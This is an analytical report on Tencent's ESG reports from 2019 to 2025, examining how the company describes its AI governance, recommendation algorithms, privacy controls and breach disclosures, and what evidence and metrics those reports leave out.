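# Tencent's ESG reports on AI ethics, data governance and responsible AI

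## What are Tencent's ESG reports, and who checks them?

Tencent is a Chinese internet company founded in 1998 and based in Shenzhen. It runs the messaging app Weixin and its international version, WeChat, publishes video games, and sells advertising, payment and cloud services. More than a billion people use its communication platforms. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 2004, so it must publish a yearly environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. Such a report describes a company's effect on the environment, how it treats employees, users and suppliers, and how its board and managers run it. Tencent's is also the main public account of how the company governs artificial intelligence (AI), algorithms and user data.

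Investors are the most important readers. Fund managers consult ESG reports when they decide what to hold and what to raise with management, and rating agencies use them to grade companies. Tencent says it also wants to inform users, employees, business partners, regulators, charities and the media. The latest edition, Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025*, came out on 9 April 2026 and runs to 95 pages. It is the company's own account of itself, and within the exchange's rules Tencent decides what to include and in how much detail.

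### A duty under the listing rules

The Hong kong exchange (HKEX) requires Tencent to report under its ESG Reporting Code, Appendix C2 of the Main Board Listing Rules. Under Part B, which is mandatory, a listed company must include a board statement on ESG oversight, explain how it applied the Code's reporting principles, and say which parts of the business the report covers. Part C lists the subjects, from emissions (A1) to community investment (B8), on a "comply or explain" basis, meaning that the company gives the information or states why it does not. Part D covers climate. Privacy falls under section B6, product responsibility. AI falls there too because no other section fits it better.

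In its 2025 report, Tencent uses the "explain" option for three of the Code's indicators, which it declares irrelevant to its business: packaging material, the share of products recalled for health and safety reasons, and quality assurance and recall procedures. The last two belong to B6, a section designed with physical goods in mind.

Hong Kong first made ESG reporting comply-or-explain for financial years starting in 2016. Tencent's ESG report was at first a chapter of the annual report. In Tencent's *2020 Annual Report*, that chapter fills 53 pages between the corporate governance report and the auditor's report. Tencent (2022) published the 2021 ESG report separately, with a materiality assessment and an assurance report, and has done the same for every edition since. The 2023 report has about 115 pages, twenty more than the 2025 report.

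The reports do not cover the whole group. For 2025, Tencent widened their scope to the group headquarters and the wholly owned subsidiaries it manages directly. The workforce tables therefore cover 87,412 employees, compared with 115,849 in the annual report, which also includes other subsidiaries and consolidated investment companies. Two listed subsidiaries, Tencent Music Entertainment and China Literature, appear in some sections but not in the environmental and workforce data. A general statement about "our" practice therefore does not always refer to the same companies.

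### Who answers for the report

Tencent has three tiers of responsibility for ESG. The board of directors has overall responsibility for ESG strategy and reporting, and it delegates oversight to its Corporate Governance Committee. In 2024 the committee consisted of four independent directors and a chair from the senior management of Naspers, a long-term shareholder. None of the five was a Tencent executive. The committee meets the ESG Working Group twice a year and receives progress reports in between.

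The Working Group, set up in 2021, directs Tencent's ESG work. Its co-chairs, Chief Strategy Officer James Mitchell and Chief Financial Officer John Lo, also sign the report's executive summary. An ESG Coordination Office serves as the group's secretariat. The third tier consists of "ESG Champions", employees from the business groups who carry out the plans and report back.

Five special committees sit under the Working Group, covering user privacy and data security, biodiversity, diversity and inclusion, supply chain management, and communication. Tencent says the privacy committee's job is to strengthen disclosure, evaluate whether it is feasible to join international initiatives or industry alliances, and refine internal policies. This description does not mention handling data breaches or approving new products. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2022* describes much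 the same role, including assessing which initiatives the company might join.

None of the five committees has AI as its subject, and the list of subjects has not changed since 2022. The Working Group's activities for 2025 did cover AI, including research with academic institutions and online seminars on AI safety for employees. The board's statement for that year gives carbon neutrality, social value projects, diversity and global ESG trends as examples of what the Corporate Governance Committee follows. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, so the absence of AI does not mean that the directors ignore it, but the list doesn't show that they supervise AI through the ESG structure either.

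Tencent reviews its ESG report internally before publication. The Corporate Governance Committee and the board reviewed and approved the 2023 report. Since the 2024 edition, the board's Audit Committee has also reviewed the report, which makes the process somewhat closer to the one for financial statements.

### How Tencent decides what matters

A company cannot report on everything, and the Code expects it to concentrate on what is "material". Tencent establishes this through a materiality assessment, a survey and analysis that it commissions from outside firms. The 2025 exercise had three steps:

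- The first was a list of candidate topics, which came from Tencent's strategy and businesses, from the Code and international reporting standards, and from general trends. It had 30 entries.
- Next came the consultation. Directors, senior managers and investors gave interviews, while employees, users, business partners, regulators, academics, media and communities answered online surveys. Tencent counts more than 3,200 valid responses.
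- Finally, Tencent placed the topics on a chart, the materiality matrix, with business impact on one axis and environmental and social impact on the other.

"Responsible AI" is number 22 on the 2025 list, separate from data privacy (20) and data and cyber security (21). Its position on the chart is hard to interpret because the axes run from low to high with no scale, and Tencent publishes no scores. Tencent's undated web page *Materiality assessment* explains that topics in the upper right quadrant are highly material, and names them. The 2022 report did the same, listing data privacy and cyber security first. The 2025 report has no such list, so Tencent doesn't state in words whether responsible AI belongs to the top group.

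Tencent lists the five topics "most recognised" by users and by employees, and responsible AI is on neither list. The users' topics are attracting and keeping talent, digital solutions for environmental protection, employee pay and well-being, data and cyber security, and data privacy. The employees' topics are a safe online environment for minors, talent, data privacy, digital solutions for environmental protection, and the digital upgrade of the real economy. Tencent does not say what it means by "recognised", so the lists may not show that users and employees care little about responsible AI. Both lists appear on a page of awards and ratings, under the heading of recognition from stakeholders, so the word could mean that respondents thought Tencent was doing well on these topics. That would explain why users of a messaging app put staff pay in their top five.

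Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2024* is the first to list a topic that names AI, with "AI Safety and Governance" as number 14 of 30. A year later, Tencent had renamed the topic "Responsible AI". The 2022 list has 27 topics, none of them on AI. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2023* lists 33, and the closest to AI is "Technological Ethics". The list on the undated web page has no AI topic either. It must be older than the 2022 report because it lacks biodiversity and educational technology, which Tencent added that year.

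Tencent's 2022 and 2023 ESG reports each have a section on responsible AI, although the assessments behind them did not include it among the topics to rank. Tencent says the assessment determines what the report covers, but it wrote about responsible AI for at least two years before asking anyone how much the subject mattered.

The survey received just over 3,200 responses in 2025, down from more than 6,000 in 2024. Tencent gives no breakdown by group and no weights, so a reader cannot tell whether the result mainly reflects users, employees or suppliers. For a company with over a billion users, this is weak evidence of what users want, though it may be good enough to rank topics roughly.

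### What the outside checks cover

In the 2025 board statement, the directors write that "this report has obtained limited assurance" from a professional third party. Tencent specifies in the appendix that it engaged the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for limited assurance on "selected ESG KPIs" (key performance indicators). The assurance therefore does not cover the rest of the report, including nearly all of its prose.

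PwC worked under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on information other than historical financial statements. Limited assurance involves less work than an audit, mainly enquiries and analysis. The accountant concludes that nothing has come to light to suggest a material error, whereas an audit ends in a positive opinion that the figures are fairly stated. Tencent described PwC's task for 2023 in nearly the same terms.

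Tencent's description of PwC's assurance work mentions neither AI nor privacy. The tables of yearly indicators in the 2025 appendix cover greenhouse gases, energy, water, waste and the workforce (headcount, turnover, injuries and training), and the 2023 tables are likewise split between environment and employment. None of them has a row for AI incidents, model evaluations, privacy complaints or requests for user data. The indicators selected for PwC to check most likely came from these tables. Tencent's statements about AI and privacy are best treated as the company's own claims, except for any figure the assurance statement lists.

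The most demanding check covers emissions. SGS, an inspection and certification company, separately verified Tencent's greenhouse gas figures for 2025 and gave reasonable assurance, a higher level than PwC's. It worked on five days in February and March 2026, using the standard ISO 14064-3 and a materiality threshold of 5%, and confirmed a total of 5,965,347.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. SGS also gave reasonable assurance on the 2024 figures. The report contains no comparable check of its account of AI.

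Tencent reports that its cloud business, Tencent Cloud, now holds certification under ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, along with many security and privacy certificates. For these, an outside body has examined how the business organises its work, but not whether the ESG report describes that work correctly. Certificates for the cloud business also do not cover Weixin or games.

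### Where AI fits in the reporting frameworks

Besides the Code, Tencent refers to several voluntary frameworks. The most relevant one here comes from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), whose metrics tell investors what to compare within an industry. Those for internet companies carry the code TC-IM. An index at the back of each report links every section to the provisions that it is supposed to answer. For the chapter on product governance, the 2025 index reads as follows:

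| Section | HKEX Code | SASB metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy | B6, B6.5 | TC-IM-220a.1 |
| Cyber and Data Security | B6 | TC-IM-230a.1, TC-IM-230a.2 |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence | B6 | none |
| Trustworthy Internet Platform | B6, B6.2, B6.3 | TC-IM-220a.1 |

"B6" alone refers to the general disclosure at the start of that section, where a company describes its policies and its compliance with the law. Numbers after the point refer to specific indicators. For instance, B6.2 covers complaints and B6.5 covers consumer data protection. The AI section is the only one of the four marked "B6" with no specific indicator.

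The entry was longer in the 2023 index, where Tencent also tied the AI section to two SASB metrics, TC-IM-220a.1 and TC-IM-230a.2, and to two standards of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), another voluntary framework. In the 2024 edition Tencent dropped the GRI column for the whole report and removed both SASB codes from the AI section, though it kept them for privacy and security. Little was lost. Under the SASB metrics, companies describe their policies on advertising and privacy and their approach to data security risks, while the GRI standards concern infrastructure investment and indirect economic effects. None of them measures anything about AI, so the shorter entry is arguably more honest. Tencent compiles the index itself, and the 2024 version contains at least one apparent mistake. It assigns TC-IM-230a.2, the data security metric, to a section on employee communication, presumably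 in place of TC-IM-330a.2, which is about employee engagement.

The Code's more demanding rules on climate lead Tencent to report in more detail. The Code devotes a whole part to climate, and Tencent's 2025 appendix has eight numbered tables of climate and nature information, including dated targets and three years of data. For AI, Tencent can satisfy B6 by describing its policies, without publishing any figures.

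## What do the reports say about AI ethics and algorithms?

The Code lets Tencent decide what to write about AI, and the text has changed a good deal between editions. Some principles are left out of one edition and return in a later one, and some policies are named in some years but not in others. The 2025 report describes the widest set of controls so far, but an older edition is more precise on some points, especially the handling of training data.

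### Up to 2022: four principles and a data policy

Tencent dates its AI principles to 2018, before AI ethics was a regular subject of its ESG reports. The principles are that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. In January 2019 the fund manager Hermes met the company and encouraged it to cover AI ethics in its next ESG report. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* for 2019 covers five subjects: environment, workplace, community, supply chain management and product responsibility. AI could only come under the last. By the time of Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2021* (2022), AI had its own section, "AI for Good", in the chapter on responsible products.

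In its 2021 ESG report, Tencent also mentions its *Explainable AI Development Report 2022*, which it calls the first Chinese report on explainable AI, meaning methods that help people understand why a model produced a given result. The work dates from 2022, since that year is in its title and the ESG report that mentions it appeared in April 2022. Some sources give 2021, probably because the ESG report covers that year.

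Tencent's 2022 report has two pages on responsible AI. One describes useful applications, such as hearing aids, pathology and the search for pulsars, and contains all of the section's figures, such as the 22 pulsars found in a year. The other covers governance. Tencent lists the four principles there without defining them and refers readers to a 2019 article on the World Economic Forum's website. It also reports a new internal course on technology ethics for its developers.

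The governance page is most useful for its account of the Tencent AI Data Security Management Policy, which all of the company's businesses must follow:

- Teams may use only the types and quantities of data that they need for a clear and reasonable purpose.
- The policy prohibits illegal trade in AI data and the disclosure of personal information.
- Sensitive data gets stronger protection, and employees receive only the access that their work requires.
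- Those who use AI data must regularly assess its security, and there is a procedure for destroying it.

The three later editions are less exact about data for AI. Tencent names the policy again in the 2023 and 2024 reports but leaves out the rules. With rules like these, an investor or journalist can ask specific questions, such as how often Tencent has destroyed a dataset under the procedure.

### 2023 and 2024: the arrival of generative AI

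Tencent introduced its large language model, Hunyuan, in 2023, and the AI section of its report grew to three pages. The main addition was the AI Technology Committee, which coordinates AI work across the group and reviews projects. Tencent says the committee also ensures that AI systems are fair, transparent, private and secure. Working groups under the committee cover particular technologies, including image recognition, recommendation algorithms and large language models.

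A second named policy sets out how Tencent evaluates and approves new products and features that use AI-generated content. Tencent also says its engineers follow academic research on new attack techniques, reproduce them and test them on Hunyuan to fix weaknesses before release. The section refers to "AI governance principles" without listing them and no longer mentions the ethics course.

The 2023 edition lists several outside assessments of Hunyuan. In September 2023 the model received a "Trustworthy AI" certificate in an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In December it passed an official Chinese test of compliance with standards for large models. Tencent says the test covered generality, intelligence and security. It gives no scores for either assessment.

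In its 2024 report, Tencent renames the section "AI Safety Governance" and brings back the four principles. It groups its controls under data, algorithms and operations. It also reports signing the AI Safety Commitment, a voluntary industry pledge, and helping to draft two international standards for testing the security of generative AI.

Tencent adds that more than 1,000 employees took part in internal security assessments of AI, which looked at content, privacy and the models themselves. This is the only figure in the AI sections of the 2022 to 2025 reports that measures Tencent's effort to make its AI safe. Tencent does not say what the employees found.

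### The system in the 2025 report

In the 2025 report, Tencent replaced the four principles with five longer ones, the Responsible AI Principles:

1. AI should always serve humanity, in keeping with the company's "Tech for Good" mission.
2. Tencent keeps improving how it manages AI risks, especially to privacy, data security and fairness, and from misuse.
3. It identifies and responds to risks during development, deployment and operation, sets "safety red lines" and improves its protective measures over time.
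4. It tells users what AI can and cannot do, with clear explanations or labels.
5. It works with others in the industry on technical standards and on responsible development.

The executive summary presents these principles as governing AI across all of Tencent's businesses, and Tencent has also published them on a separate web page. The old principles included "comprehensible" and "controllable", which are properties that a system has or lacks, at least in part. The new ones mostly describe what the company does. The second and third would be hard to breach, because Tencent decides what counts as an improvement and doesn't publish its red lines. The fourth is the easiest to check, because users can see whether an explanation or label is there. One of the original four principles said that people must be able to control an AI system, but none of the five new ones says this.

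#### Who is in charge

The committee from 2023, now called the AI Technical Committee in English, is part of a group-level Technical Committee of senior managers and technical heads. The AI committee's members lead the AI teams in Tencent's business groups. They oversee working groups on AI evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms, and are responsible for development guidelines, performance evaluation and ethical questions.

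The committee therefore consists of people whose teams build the technology. They know the systems well but have an interest in seeing them launched. According to the 2024 report, the committee is responsible for promoting AI within the company as well as evaluating projects. Tencent mentions no outside members and does not say how often the committee meets, how many projects it has examined or whether it can stop one.

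#### Four areas of control

Tencent now groups its controls into four areas, having split the operations part of the 2024 scheme into security safeguards and operational compliance.

On data governance, Tencent says it restricts access to training data, audits its sources, and filters or anonymises risky material before training. It also says it has built a privacy system that removes identifying details from training data. The description doesn't state where the data comes from. Neither the AI section nor the privacy section of the 2025 report states whether Tencent trains its models on what people write or upload in its products.

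On algorithm governance, Tencent says it considers privacy, misuse, bias and fairness from the design stage. Technical, security, operational and legal staff jointly review how an algorithm works and reaches decisions. To align its models with ethical standards, Tencent uses two standard industry methods, supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred behaviour). It uses different checks for different products to counter hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

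The security safeguards are the most concrete part. Tencent's staff attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, known as red-teaming. An auditing platform scans for vulnerabilities, including in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. While a model is running, a security gateway blocks attacks such as attempts to steal computing power, extract data or manipulate the model through hidden or malicious instructions.

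Operational compliance covers products in use, including the monitoring of content and the labelling of AI-generated text, images and video.

#### Reviews before and after launch

Before Tencent launches a model, several departments jointly assess whether it is safe and complies with regulations. After the launch, Tencent uses automated monitoring and manual sampling to track accuracy, stability, fairness, bias and inappropriate content. Users can report problems in the product, on the website or through the Tencent Guardian service, and technical teams use this feedback to improve the models.

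This sequence is sensible, and it covers the time after launch, when many problems first appear. But Tencent doesn't say how much bias or how many errors would delay a product. The law also requires part of the review. Since August 2023, providers in China have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.

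Tencent named two internal AI policies in its 2023 and 2024 reports. In the AI section of its 2025 report, it mentions only "standardised protocols" for development, testing and deployment. These protocols may well be stricter than the earlier policies, but they are harder to ask about because Tencent doesn't name them.

#### ISO 42001

Tencent Cloud is the only part of Tencent certified under ISO 42001. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that this management system exists and works.

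The certificate is good evidence that Tencent Cloud has an organised process. It does not show that a particular model is accurate, fair or hard to misuse, because ISO 42001 sets no minimum score for any of these and lets the organisation decide which risks it accepts.

### Recommendation algorithms: law and choice

An algorithm chooses much of what users see on Video Accounts, the short-video service inside Weixin. Tencent discusses such algorithms mostly outside the AI section. The 2023 report mentions a team for algorithm security and compliance that regularly assesses the company's own products. In 2025, Tencent signed the Nanning Declaration on Algorithms for Good and published a short illustrated guide to how Video Accounts recommends content. It says it is also improving the tools users have for managing their preferences and looking for a better balance between relevant and varied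 content. According to the privacy section of Tencent's *2025年环境、社会及管治报告*, the Chinese edition of the report, users can switch off personalised content and advertising.

Chinese regulations require much of this. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, require providers to publish the basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms of their services. Tencent describes what it explains to users in almost the same words. It also cites by name a second set of rules, on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025.

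| What Tencent reports | What Chinese rules require | What Tencent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how recommendations work | Publish principles, purposes and main mechanisms | An illustrated guide for Video Accounts |
| Lets users switch off personalised content | Offer a convenient way to switch it off | Nothing evident |
| Improves the management of preferences | Let users choose or delete the tags behind recommendations | Possibly finer controls, but no details |
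| Protects minors and older people | Meet specific duties towards both groups | Not clear from the description |
| Balances relevant and varied content | Encouraged, with no fixed measure | Its own choice of method |
| Puts visible labels and hidden markers on AI content | Both, with the hidden marker in the file's data | Nothing evident |
| Has creators declare AI content and flags suspected cases | Both | Its own detection tools |

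Compliance still matters to users, and a company can meet a duty well or badly. The Video Accounts guide benefits users if it helps them understand their feed. But treating the whole list as evidence of voluntary responsibility would give Tencent too much credit.

Even the voluntary steps had some official encouragement. In November 2024, Chinese regulators began a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms, including feeds that keep showing people similar content. Tencent introduced its measures on transparency and variety the following year. It publishes no figures on how many people have switched off personalisation or whether feeds have become more varied.

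Labelling has a similar history. In 2023, well before the new labelling rules, Weixin already had guidance for creators who use AI-generated content. But China's "deep synthesis" regulations had required labels on some realistic artificial content since January of that year. Tencent's detection tools probably go furthest beyond what the law requires, since platforms must flag content they detect as suspect but can largely choose how to look for it. The tools' value depends on how much unlabelled material they find and how often they flag genuine work by mistake, but Tencent reports neither figure.

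### Safety, security and severe risks

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, in the sense that a system does no harm, and security, in the sense of protection against attackers, and Tencent's English reports translate it inconsistently. The pledge that Tencent signed in December 2024 has a single Chinese title, but Tencent translates it as the "AI Safety Commitment" in the English report for 2024 and the "AI Security Commitment" in the one for 2025. Elsewhere, the English edition has "AI safety and security" where the Chinese uses *anquan* once.

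Tencent's most detailed measures are about security: vulnerability scans, protection against malicious instructions and prevention of data leaks. Its text on how models themselves should behave is more general, although a reader who sees the term "AI safety" may think of models that deceive people, give dangerous advice or act against their operators' wishes.

The Commitment comes from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, and Tencent was among the first to sign. In the 2024 report, Tencent listed four of its measures: creating security teams, assessing safety, protecting data and increasing transparency. A year later, Tencent listed its priorities under the pledge as benchmarks for security evaluation, supply chain security and application testing, and no longer included transparency. Tencent mentions no deadline, outside review or penalty in either year,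 so the pledge is mainly a public statement that others can hold the company to.

The AI sections of the four reports from 2022 to 2025 do not discuss severe risks from advanced models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or escaping human control. The 2025 report does list value alignment and the security of AI agents as research subjects, and "prevention of technological misuse" could include almost anything. The "safety red lines" might also cover such dangers, but Tencent doesn't say where they lie. The 2022 report comes closest to the subject by linking to a World Economic Forum article with a title about saving humanity from "rogue AI".

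Tencent may test for such risks without reporting it, but the 2025 report doesn't describe any tests that a model must pass before public release. This omission is important because Tencent releases many Hunyuan models openly, for text, images, video and 3D content. Once others have downloaded a model, the company can't recall it or put it behind a security gateway.

### How much evidence is there?

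The AI section of the 2025 report contains no test results, incident counts, examples of launches that Tencent refused or delayed, or targets for any of these. Its few numbers describe the technology's reach: more than 700 uses of AI, and a translation model for 33 languages and five dialects.

Tencent gave the same figure, "more than 700", for 2024, so either the number hardly grew during a year of rapid AI adoption or the company did not update it. The "over 600" in the 2023 report is not comparable because it counted only uses of Tencent's foundation model. The figure indicates how widely Tencent uses AI but not how well the company controls it, and more uses require more supervision.

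Tencent mentions that its privacy system for AI won a gold award in a national competition in November 2025, and that the research firms Gartner and Forrester listed Tencent Cloud as a representative vendor of AI security testing and of tools for managing bots and agents. This recognition may help customers choose a supplier, but it has little bearing on whether Tencent's own chatbots and feeds treat people fairly.

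The named committees and procedures are useful because they establish who is responsible and what Tencent claims to do, so investors and regulators can ask for minutes, review criteria or results. People outside the company can also read the Video Accounts guide, look for labels on AI-generated videos, try the switch for personalised content, and run their own tests on the open models. But they cannot examine the joint pre-launch reviews, on which much of the system depends.

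Tencent could publish more without giving away technical secrets. Elsewhere in the 2025 report, it says that customer service for its consumer products handled 186 million complaints, but not how many were about AI. Tencent also discloses that its anti-fraud department dealt with more than 70 cases of serious misconduct in 2025 and that over 90 people lost their jobs as a result. The number of AI products that reviewers sent back for changes each year would be no more sensitive than those misconduct figures.

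## What do the reports say about privacy and data security?

Tencent writes far more about privacy and security than about AI. Its 2025 report has nine pages on privacy and security and three on AI. Tencent gives a few figures, such as how fast staff must contain an attack and how many employees took part in training, but almost none on what happens to users' data.

### The stated approach

In its 2025 report, Tencent lists six principles for user privacy:

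- **Information security:** use technology and management processes to prevent leaks, damage and loss.
- **Reasonableness and necessity:** collect only the data that a product or service needs.
- **Confidentiality of communications:** keep users' communications confidential, in line with the law.
- **Clarity and transparency:** explain in simple language how Tencent handles personal information.
- **User choice and control:** give users settings to manage their information.
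- **Privacy by design:** build privacy protection into products during development.

The same six appear in the 2022 report under slightly different names. Tencent condenses them into a method called "Person, Button, Data", which it explained more fully in 2022. "Person" means putting users' needs first and telling them how the company uses their data. "Button" means people should be able to manage their data by pressing a button or filling in a form. "Data" refers to the security staff and technology that protect it. The method may help product designers, but most of it restates legal duties. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both require clear notice, limited collection, and ways for people to see, correct and delete their data.

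Every product must pass a privacy compliance review before launch. Tencent also carries out privacy impact assessments, which examine how a product's use of personal data could harm users. In the 2023 report, Tencent called these assessments "a compulsory step in product development and operations". In the 2025 report, it said it conducts them "as needed". The new wording may be closer to the law, since the PIPL requires assessments only for certain activities, such as handling sensitive data or sending data abroad. But Tencent doesn't explain the change or say how many assessments it carried out and how often they led to product changes.

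Suppliers that process data for Tencent first go through questionnaires and a review of their qualifications. They then sign a data processing agreement that requires them to use measures such as encryption and anonymisation and allows Tencent to audit them. Tencent does not report how often it does so. It shares personal information with other companies only with explicit consent, but with wide exceptions for cases where a contract makes sharing necessary or the law otherwise permits it.

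### Who is in charge

Tencent presents a new group-level privacy committee as one of its main governance achievements of 2025. Its earlier reports describe something similar:

| Report | Body | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Personal Information Protection and Data Compliance Management Taskforce | CEO, President and heads of seven business groups |
| 2023 | The same taskforce | CEO, President and heads of six business groups |
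| 2024 | A "specialised virtual task force" | Set up by senior executives, with no members named |
| 2025 | Personal Information Protection and Data Compliance Committee | Senior executives, with no members named |

The committee has nearly the same name as the taskforce and much the same job, which is to set policy and oversee how the business groups carry it out. A standing committee may have more authority than a "virtual" taskforce, and Tencent describes the chain of responsibility more clearly in 2025. The head of each product department is responsible for that product's compliance. Privacy officers, including those that the PIPL and the GDPR require, coordinate the work and report to the committee. Still, this looks more like a reorganisation of existing oversight than a new layer of control. Readers also no longer learn whether the CEO and the President are personally involved, which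 the 2022 and 2023 reports made clear.

Tencent does not say how often the privacy committee meets. The Security Technology Committee meets monthly and can take serious matters to a decision-making committee of senior executives.

The PIPL also requires very large platforms to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how they protect personal information. Tencent mentions no such body in the privacy section of its 2025 report. The "independent team" that carries out audits appears to consist of Tencent employees.

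### Named policies

In the privacy section of its 2023 report, Tencent named six internal data policies, covering data security management, employees' handling of personal information, secure system operation, database operation, privacy testing and data sharing. In the previous year's report, Tencent also explained each listed policy's purpose in a sentence or two.

None of the six names appears in the privacy and security sections of the 2024 or 2025 report. In 2024, Tencent named other documents, including guidelines on minors and for game developers. In 2025, it named a specification for internal privacy audits, a policy on security incidents, and two documents that anyone can read online, the Tencent Privacy Policy and the Children's Privacy Protection Statement. The older policies may well still be in force under the same names, but as with the AI policies, leaving the names out gives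 outsiders less to ask about.

### Certificates and awards

Tencent's privacy and security certificates cover more of the group than its ISO 42001 certificate for AI does. According to the 2025 report, Weixin is certified to ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. Weixin and QQ, Tencent's other large messaging service, have level 3 certification under China's cybersecurity protection scheme. Weixin, QQ and WeChat also have a privacy certification from the American company TrustArc. Tencent Cloud, the advertising business and the workplace app WeCom also have ISO 27701, which extends ISO 27001 to privacy. Tencent does not list ISO 27701 for Weixin, which holds the most personal communication.

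Accountants also audit Tencent Cloud's controls on security, availability and confidentiality every six months. These audits are probably the most useful outside check on privacy and data security, because Tencent's own products run on that cloud and customers can obtain the audit reports. However, they cover the infrastructure, not what a product team does with the data stored there.

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, gave Tencent a Gold Award at its Privacy-Friendly Awards in 2023 and 2025. Tencent also won the prize for the best data breach response plan. Recognition from a regulator carries more weight than an industry prize, but Tencent does not explain the criteria. Judging by its title, the second prize is for preparing for breaches, not for having few of them. The commissioner enforces Hong Kong's privacy law, which is separate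 from the PIPL that governs Weixin on the mainland.

### Response times and training

The 2025 report contains the most precise security commitments so far. Tencent sets its staff these limits:

- 30 minutes to contain an intrusion;
- 3 minutes to start restoring a service after a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood it with traffic;
- 2 hours to deal with a critical vulnerability;
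- 3 days to deal with an ordinary one.

These limits are demanding, and Tencent gave none in the 2023 or 2024 security sections. But they are targets, and Tencent does not report how often its teams met them. It also does not say when it starts measuring the time. If the 30 minutes start when someone notices an intruder, they don't include the time the intruder was there before that.

In 2022, Tencent counted about 5.5 billion malicious probes and attacks on its own businesses and 600,000 denial-of-service attacks, most of them aimed at cloud customers. These counts do not show whether any attacks succeeded, and Tencent has not repeated them in the security sections of its reports since.

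The training numbers have risen steeply:

| Year | What Tencent counted | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Employees in specialised information security training | 11,138 | 23,611 |
| 2024 | Participants in special information security training | 33,145 | 69,724 |
| 2025 | Employees in information security and privacy training | over 61,000 | not given |

The first two rows are roughly comparable, at about 2.1 hours per person in both years, although "participants" could include people who took two courses. The 2025 figure also includes privacy training, so it does not show that security training nearly doubled. That figure equals about 70% of the 87,412 employees in the workforce tables. Tencent says that some security courses are mandatory for everyone, so either the figure leaves out part of the mandatory programme or many employees did not take it.

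### Three statements about breaches

Tencent has described its record on data breaches differently in each of its last three reports. For 2023, Tencent reported no "significant" incidents. For 2024, it reported "no recorded occurrences of cybersecurity or data breach incidents". For 2025, it reported no incidents or breaches that "had, or could have had, a material impact on business operations".

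The 2024 statement is the strongest because it has no threshold. It would have been false if Tencent had recorded the theft of 10,000 users' addresses. The 2025 statement could still be true after such a theft, since losing those addresses would hardly disturb the operations of a company this large. The 2025 statement is also about harm to the business, not to the people whose data leaked.

This does not mean that there were breaches in 2025, since the 2023 statement was also qualified and 2024 may be the exception. The 2024 claim is also hard to take literally. In the same report, Tencent describes a team that works around the clock, investigates intrusions and removes backdoors (hidden means of access) and Trojans (disguised malicious programs). It would be very unusual for a company of Tencent's size to go a year without any security incident, so Tencent probably used a narrow definition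 of "incident", which it doesn't give.

### The missing numbers

Tencent says that when governments, courts or police forces request information about its users, it consults internal and external lawyers and follows three principles. It applies its documented processes fairly in all countries, taking account of differences in their laws. Where the law and circumstances permit, it tells the users concerned and lets them respond. It reviews every request carefully, so that its response is lawful and respects users' rights.

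The principles are reasonable, but the 2022 to 2025 reports do not include the number of requests Tencent received, the countries they came from, or how often it handed over data. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell how often it refuses requests. Other companies publish them. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* lists the number of requests, the number of accounts concerned and the percentage of cases in which Meta produced some data. *P11(a). Data about government demands for user information*, a standard Ranking Digital Rights uses to score technology companies, also calls for a breakdown by country that includes the company's home government.

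Chinese law may restrict what Tencent can publish about requests from Chinese authorities. Tencent does not give this as a reason, and such a restriction would not obviously prevent it from publishing the number of requests from elsewhere.

The SASB standard for internet companies also asks for such counts. Its metrics on privacy and data security include the following:

| Metric | What it asks for | Tencent's 2025 report |
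|---|---|---|
| 220a.1 | Policies on targeted advertising and user privacy | Cited, with a description |
| 220a.2 | Number of users whose information the company uses for secondary purposes | Not cited |
| 220a.3 | Money lost in legal proceedings over user privacy | Not cited |
| 220a.4 | Number of law enforcement requests, number of users concerned, share that led to disclosure | Not cited |
| 220a.5 | Countries where governments require monitoring, blocking, filtering or censorship of core products | Not cited |
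| 230a.1 | Number of data breaches, share involving personal data, number of users affected | Cited, without the numbers |
| 230a.2 | How the company identifies and handles security risks | Cited, with a description |

Tencent answers the two metrics that require a description. For 230a.1, it says only that no breach was material and gives none of the three required numbers. The 2024 statement came closer, since "no recorded occurrences" amounts to reporting zero.

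Tencent's 2023 index also cited metrics 220a.3 and 220a.5, but Tencent dropped both a year later. For 220a.3, the 2023 index referred readers to the security section, which gives no sum for legal losses, so dropping that metric removed less information than it seems.

These metrics are voluntary, so Tencent breaks no rule by leaving them out. But it could easily report at least part of 220a.5. Mainland China would have to be on its list, since Chinese law requires platforms to stop the spread of prohibited content.

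### Outside evidence on confidentiality

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, conducted the most relevant independent test of the confidentiality principle. It had earlier found that WeChat censored messages only for accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. *We Chat, They Watch* (Knockel, Parsons and colleagues, 2020) examined whether WeChat monitored accounts registered elsewhere.

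The researchers could not inspect Tencent's servers, so they used two conversations, one with only accounts registered outside China and one that included an account registered in China. WeChat identified banned files by their hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes when the file changes. The researchers slightly altered politically sensitive images and documents to give them new fingerprints that could not yet be on a blacklist. They sent these files in the first conversation, waited, and then sent them in the second, where WeChat blocked them at once. The new fingerprints could only have been on the blacklist if WeChat had analysed the files sent between the foreign accounts.

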